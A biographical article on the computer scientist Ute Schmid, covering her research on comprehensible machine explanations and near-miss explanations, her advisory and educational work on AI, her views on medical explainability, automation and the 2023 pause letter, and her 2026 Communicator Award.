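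The strategy was for finding faults. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one broken component and had to choose the first test. The best test splits the possibly broken components as evenly as possible, so either result rules out about half of them. After training on circuits, participants also had to find a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works.

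An inductive logic programming (ILP) system learned the rules. Two code models, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder2 15B, described them in English, and DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined the descriptions into an explanation. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini then graded the explanations. The researchers made the final choice from the top quarter, because some highly rated explanations contained serious mistakes, such as ignoring how the circuit was connected.

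Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144: 40 learned without explanations, 62 received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short ones by experts. In the planned analysis, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well at the start. Among them, the experts' explanations raised scores on the circuits by about one standard deviation compared with no explanation, while the language models' longer explanations gave no advantage.

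The title attributes the failure to the language models, but the experts' explanations had no overall effect either. The experts' advantage appeared only after the researchers divided the participants into smaller groups, and such findings often fail to replicate. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well current ones would teach. It is more useful as evidence that a language model's ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation teaches anything, because the judging models preferred the new explanations to the earlier studies' handwritten templates, which had helped people learn.

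### Near misses

These explanations all state a rule or a strategy, but Schmid also worked on explanations that show where a concept stops applying. The idea comes from Patrick Winston, who showed in 1970 that a program learns what an arch is faster if it sees near misses, such as two pillars with a roof but no gap between them. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021) had the machine produce near misses to teach a person.

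Suppose a system has learned this rule:

```
grandfather(A,B) :- male(A), parent(A,C), parent(C,B).
```

The rule classifies Ian as Kate's grandfather because he is male and a parent of Tom, who is a parent of Kate. To explain this, the method makes a minimal change to the rule, replacing "male" with "female". It then searches the family for people who fit the changed rule but not the original, favoring those who keep as much of the original case as possible. Here, Tom's mother, Jodie, replaces Ian, while Tom and Kate keep their roles. The resulting explanation is that Jodie is not Kate's grandfather because she is not male.

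Another change replaces "parent" with "child" in both places. This leads to Mat, who is Tom's child and so Ian's grandson. Mat takes Ian's position and Ian takes Kate's. Because two people have changed position, the method ranks this case as further away. The case is still useful because it shows that the relation runs in only one direction.

A person has to specify which predicates are opposites, and the method slows down quickly as the number of people or objects grows. With ten people, a simple version may have to check 999 alternative assignments for each candidate. Rabold and colleagues acknowledged that this would not be feasible in large domains.

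Seventy-three people compared four kinds of explanation for "grandfather" and for Winston's arches. For "grandfather", they chose the general rule in 43 per cent of comparisons, a positive example in 37 per cent, the near miss in 17 per cent and a more distant negative example in 3 per cent. But they rated the near miss best for understanding what the concept excludes, at 4.30 out of 5 against 2.95 for the rule. They also rated it best for this purpose for the arches, but only just ahead of the distant negative example.

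These figures measure what people prefer, which is a weaker test than in the experiments with Muggleton, where an explanation counted as good only if it improved performance. The participants presumably also knew the concept of a grandfather already. A stronger test would use an unfamiliar concept and count how many cases people classified correctly after seeing a near miss.

### Correcting the reason as well as the answer

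Rabold and colleagues also applied the method to files, as part of Dare2Del, a DFG-funded project on an assistant that suggests which files to delete. In their example, a file is irrelevant if the same folder contains a newer file of the same type. The nearest miss for an old image is therefore a more recent image in the same folder, which shows the user that the old image is irrelevant because of its age.

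An explanation of this kind lets the user correct the system's reason for a decision. Suppose the assistant proposes deleting an old photograph. If the user refuses, the system gains a negative example to learn from. But the user might agree for a different reason, perhaps because the photograph is blurred. A system that records only "yes" or "no" would count this as a success and keep its rule, and might later propose deleting a sharp photograph that the user values. If the user can also reject the reason, the system has to look for a better rule. Schmid calls this interactive learning with mutual explanations, because the person and the machine both give reasons. She and Bettina Finzel, one of her collaborators, have worked on the same approach for medical diagnosis, where a doctor may accept a diagnosis but not the grounds for it.

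Rabold and colleagues used a randomly generated file system and assumed the rule instead of learning it. Their example shows that the method can produce sensible explanations for files, but not that those explanations help people make better decisions. Schmid was still presenting Dare2Del in December 2024, according to the list of her talks at the University of Bamberg.

From 2020 to 2025 she also led Comprehensible AI, a project group at Fraunhofer IIS, while keeping her chair at the University of Bamberg. Fraunhofer IIS is an institute of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's main organisation for applied research. She applies her work mainly to medical images, industrial quality control, and education. In 2022 she and Oliver Scholz of Fraunhofer IIS gave a talk on machine learning for images of plants, including learning from users' corrections.

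## Public offices, teaching and positions on AI, to 2026

Schmid took on more public offices after 2020, while she was also leading the Fraunhofer group. The most important is probably at the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) in Munich, an institute of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities where computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists study how digital technology changes society. She joined its board of directors in February 2020 and its four-member executive committee on 15 March 2021, according to *The AI Scout*, a bidt profile of her from early that year. In the profile, Schmid said that social scientists who study a new technology without contact with its developers easily form misconceptions, which talking to the developers can often clear up. One of her first projects at the institute, with the computer scientist Alexander Pretschner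 and the law professor Eric Hilgendorf, was on learning through interaction between people and machines.

She now leads two projects there (bidt, *Ute Schmid receives the 2026 Communicator Award*, 2026). In pAIrProg, she studies how people write code with an AI system and how their prior knowledge affects their performance and their trust in the system. Ethyde deals with the ethics of "hybrid teams" of people and AI systems. Both projects concern appropriate trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and checking or overruling it when it is wrong.

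Prior knowledge matters because an experienced programmer can read the generated code and notice, say, that a recursive program never stops, while a beginner may be unable to tell. The beginners in Schmid's doctoral experiments often made this kind of mistake themselves, so they would probably not catch it reliably in an AI system's code.

The project's first publications, which Schmid wrote with Sonja Niemann, appeared in 2025. bidt lists preliminary results of an online study of the tasks for which computer science students use code generators, a conference paper on trust, and an article for general readers called "Copy, Paste, Trust?". A survey of this kind can establish what students use the tools for, but finding out whether they program better or worse as a result would take an experiment with a control group, like those Schmid ran in Berlin and Osnabrück.

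### Advisory bodies and learned societies

Most of her other current offices are advisory, and many of them concern schools. The dates are those of the University of Bamberg.

| Body | What it does | Schmid's role |
|---|---|---|
| Bavarian AI Council | Advises the state government on AI | Member since 2020 |
| AI in Schools, a working group of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German Informatics Society | Promotes the teaching of AI in schools | Spokesperson since 2021 |
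| Plattform Lernende Systeme | Brings together AI experts from research, business and public life | Head of the working group on technology and data science since 2022 |
| Stiftung Bildungspakt Bayern | Runs trials of new teaching methods in Bavarian schools | Scientific adviser to one trial since 2022 |
| Bavarian education ministry's specialist schools for computing and future technology | Give these subjects a larger place in the timetable | Member of the advisory board since 2023 |
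| Centre for Trustworthy AI (ZVKI) | Works on AI from the point of view of consumers | Member of the board since 2023 |
| KI-Campus | Offers free online courses on AI | Member of the advisory board since 2023 |
| AI Grid | Connects early-career AI researchers | Member of the executive board since 2024 |

Schmid was deputy chair of the GI's cognition group from 2007 to 2012 and is now a fellow of the society. She served on the editorial board of the German AI journal *KI* from 2007 to 2015 and has been on its advisory board since 2019. In 2020 she chaired the 43rd German Conference on Artificial Intelligence. She is also a fellow of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) and a member of acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, according to bidt's *Communicator Award 2026* (2026).

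At the national level, she has contributed as an expert to the German Ethics Council and to the Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a joint body of members of parliament and outside specialists. The DFG's *2026 Communicator Award Goes to Computer Scientist Ute Schmid* (2026) lists both roles. Neither body makes law, and it is hard to trace a particular rule or policy to one adviser.

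### From primary schools to small firms

Schmid began teaching computing to young children well before ChatGPT made AI a subject for schools. She founded and heads FELI, a Bamberg research group on computer science for nursery and primary schools. For more than ten years she has worked to bring the basic ideas of computer science into primary classrooms. She also trains teachers, partly through an online course on data literacy.

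Schmid developed a computer-free game that introduces primary schoolchildren to machine learning, and the toy company Haba produced it. The format suits the subject because machine learning's central idea, generalising from examples, doesn't depend on electronics. Children already generalise this way when they learn new words.

Her textbook for teenagers, *Künstliche Intelligenz selber programmieren* ("Programming Artificial Intelligence Yourself"), explains the main concepts and methods of AI and then shows readers, step by step, how to write the algorithms in Python.

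Schmid also initiated an AI experience centre for small and medium-sized firms with money from the Bavarian economics ministry, and KI-Campus names her as the centre's head. The centre worked with a specialist engineering company to build its main exhibit, a working production plant with robots and sensors. Visitors can watch machine learning and human-robot cooperation on equipment like their own, and Schmid developed workshops for them.

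According to TU Wien's profile of Schmid, her work to support women in computer science won the University of Bamberg the Minerva Gender Equality Award from Informatics Europe, an association of university departments and research laboratories. She received the Rainer Markgraf Prize in 2020 for explaining computer science, and AI in particular, to children, teachers and the public. Schmid said in *The AI Scout* that this work takes a lot of time but gives her insight into areas where people apply AI, and new questions for her research.

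### Explaining a diagnosis

The Science Media Center, which supplies journalists with comments from researchers, has asked Schmid for her opinion several times. Her most detailed contribution is to its *Explainable AI in der Medizin*, from July 2021. Boris Babic and colleagues had just warned in the journal *Science* against relying on explainable AI in health care. They criticized explanations produced after a "black box" system, whose workings nobody can follow, has reached a result. For example, after such a system classifies an image, a second method indicates which parts of the image influenced the classification. They preferred interpretable models, which people can understand directly with reasonable effort.

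Schmid found their argument plausible. She said that an explanation given after the fact can create unjustified trust and tempt people to approve a decision without scrutiny. Such an explanation shows what information the system used, which may not be the true cause of the illness. Some methods do not even guarantee that the explanation matches what the system did.

But she thought the proposed alternative too simple. Babic and colleagues had discussed methods such as regression and decision trees, which usually work on a fixed list of features for each case, such as the size of a tumour. Schmid recommended inductive logic programming (ILP), because it can also learn relations between the parts of an image. A rule might look like this, to invent a simple example:

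```
class2(S) :- tumour(T,S), muscle(M,S), invades(T,M).
```

The rule puts a tissue sample S in class 2 if it contains muscle M and a tumour T that has grown into the muscle. A decision tree could use this fact only if "tumour has invaded muscle" were already one of its features. ILP can also take existing medical knowledge into account.

Schmid also differed from Babic and colleagues in wanting both interpretable models and explanations, which they treated as alternatives. A system could mark the tumour in the image and describe in words the size, position and shape that led to the classification. It could also show a typical case, as medical textbooks do, or a near miss from another class. Doctors should then be able to correct both the explanation and the diagnosis.

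The weak point of this proposal is that the rule depends on first identifying which parts of the image are tumour and which are muscle. The best tools for that are usually neural networks, which are black boxes, so a doctor can check the reasoning about the tissues but not how the system identified them.

Among the other experts, Thomas Neumuth of Leipzig University thought the need for explainability should depend on how critical the treatment decision was. He suggested that regulators could require manufacturers to test their systems on independent reference data, or to apply the kind of after-the-fact methods that Schmid distrusted and have someone assess the results for risk. Andreas Holzinger of the Medical University of Graz was closer to Schmid's view. He wanted to measure how much causal understanding an explanation gives its user, similar to how Schmid and Muggleton had tested comprehensibility.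 He added that in Europe the law requires doctors to be able to trace how a result came about, though not necessarily at once.

Robert Ranisch, a medical ethicist at the University of Potsdam, pointed out that a doctor's mind is also a black box to the patient, who would probably choose the more reliable diagnosis over the more explainable one. He still considered some transparency necessary, since doctors have to inform their patients. His point about reliability is difficult for Schmid's position because she gave no figures on whether ILP diagnoses as accurately as a neural network. There is little reason to accept a black box if ILP is as accurate, but if it is less accurate, the patient may get a clearer explanation and a worse diagnosis.

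Peter Dabrock, a theologian at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and former chair of the German Ethics Council, rejected the article that Schmid had found plausible. He accused Babic and colleagues of inventing a sharp opposition between explainable and interpretable AI that didn't exist in research. He wanted a named person to be able to justify the decision and answer for it.

By 2025 Schmid was also considering models too large for anyone to read. That year she and Wojciech Samek, an expert on explaining neural networks, were the first two authors on a German paper about explainable AI. According to a summary by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute for AI, they and their co-authors called for tools to inspect and control large models, standard ways to correct a model without retraining it, and university teaching of explanation methods as part of AI engineering. This programme is broader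 than the one of 2021, but it still aims to let people correct the system.

### Against full automation

In *The AI Scout*, Schmid opposed fully automated AI in any field. She argued that people lose control and competence once they are no longer involved. "AI systems should encourage us and also challenge us," she said, and she did not think it was enough for people simply to approve a machine's decisions.

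This goes too far as a general rule. Few people would want to approve every message a spam filter blocks, or would miss the skill of sorting spam by hand. The argument is much stronger for work such as medicine, where someone has to notice when the system is wrong and can do so only with skills that automation would erode.

According to the same portrait, she considered it rather unlikely that anyone would ever achieve "strong AI", meaning a system with human-like general abilities, consciousness and a will of its own. A system trained to recognise traffic signs could do only that, and she had once remarked that one could almost call AI systems idiots. This description of AI as narrow is now outdated. Within two years the public was using language models that could translate, write essays and program, and their range has grown a great deal since. These abilities don't settle whether AI could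 have consciousness or a will.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which soon had thousands of signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

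Schmid signed, although she didn't believe such a halt was feasible. She explained her reasons to Alexander Jungkunz, who interviewed her and Dabrock for the newspaper *Nürnberger Nachrichten* of 24 April 2023. She said it was high time for AI researchers, technology companies and people from many parts of society to meet political decision-makers and discuss what they expected of AI in work, education, journalism and medicine, and what needed regulation. Her signature is therefore poor evidence that she wanted development to stop. She told Jungkunz that Germany had to keep up with the technology or become a customer of other countries and corporations.

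Dabrock also read the letter as a call for joint action, and doubted that its authors were naive enough to expect programmers to stop work for six months. Other experts took the proposal more literally. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, Holger Hoos, a German AI researcher who signed the letter, said he wanted to use the break to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules were needed. Urs Gasser, who studies the governance of digital technology at the Technical University of Munich, opposed the pause. In TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), he argued that the letter distracted from more important questions, and he favoured a technical inspection agency for AI.

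Schmid warned Jungkunz most vividly about disinformation. She said anyone could now ask a language model for propaganda, complete with pictures and films. The results would then flow back into the material ChatGPT draws on, so a single person could set off an avalanche. She said the effect on events like the march on the US Capitol or on campaigns against vaccination would be a "complete disaster".

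The part about ChatGPT needs a qualification that Schmid herself had made two years earlier, when she corrected the common belief that machine-learning systems are always learning. A language model doesn't take in new texts from the internet until its developers retrain it or let it search the web. False texts can contaminate later models, but more slowly than the image of an avalanche suggests, and developers can try to filter them out.

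Schmid relied on good journalism as a remedy. If no serious newspaper reported that Angela Merkel and Barack Obama had met on a beach, she could be fairly sure that the photograph was fake. Dabrock feared a growing gap between people who were willing and able to pay for such newspapers and people who made do with whatever they found online. His objection is a good one, because Schmid's test protects only those who already read and trust the serious press.

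Schmid said she didn't want to be too pessimistic, but compared the moment to the one in which nuclear scientists saw their research lead to the atomic bomb. To prevent the worst, she called for sensible regulation and for research that combines machine learning with explicit knowledge, her own field.

Schmid has also commented for the Science Media Center on the risks of AI research, on general-purpose AI, and on the European Union's AI Act. The last of these comments appeared on 31 July 2025, just before the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect.

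### Learning with AI and in spite of it

On 28 October 2026 Schmid was due to give an online lecture on AI and education for Germany's adult education centres. According to bidt's announcement, *vhs.wissen live*, AI can help with complex tasks, take over routine work and support learning, but people who delegate too much of their thinking to it may lose essential skills or never acquire them. The lecture was to cover how to design and use AI systems to prevent this.

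In 2021 Schmid had worried mainly about people who stop using a skill they already have. The newer concern that they may never acquire it is arguably more serious, because someone who has never learned to program or write an essay can't easily judge a machine's attempt. Dabrock had raised a similar fear in 2023, warning that people who let AI write for them would forget how to write.

In the experiments with Muggleton, some machine explanations helped people and others did harm, which suggests that the outcome depends on the kind of help. But the experiments lasted hours at most, whereas the warning is about effects on people over years.

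### The Communicator Award

In 2026 Schmid won the Communicator Award, a €50,000 prize that the DFG calls Germany's most important for science communication. The DFG has given it every year since 2000 together with the Stifterverband, an association through which German companies and foundations support science. A jury of communication experts led by Johannes Grave, a vice-president of the DFG, chose her from 70 applications and nominations. She received the award in Bonn on 29 June.

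The jury described Schmid as a "bridge-builder" between science, education, business and politics who has worked since the 1990s to give people a sound basis for discussing and using AI. It praised her for looking beyond the technology to its effects on individuals and society, and for choosing formats to suit each audience, from the Haba game to the workshops for firms. It also said that her work on AI-generated disinformation and on the habit of treating AI systems as human was essential. In his speech at the ceremony, Grave called it a stroke of luck that a computer scientist who works so closely with psychology was taking part in an increasingly strident debate. He noted that she had taken her subject to adult education centres, theatres and a Bamberg beer cellar.

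In its published reasons, the jury cited the variety and persistence of this work. It included no measurements of what children, teachers or managers learned from it, although Schmid uses such measurements to test explanations in her research.

Schmid said science communication was a central part of scientific responsibility, not an addition to research. In her view, people should understand both how to use AI systems and what they can and cannot do, because only then could society decide what to do with the technology. The prize money is meant to pay for more science communication.
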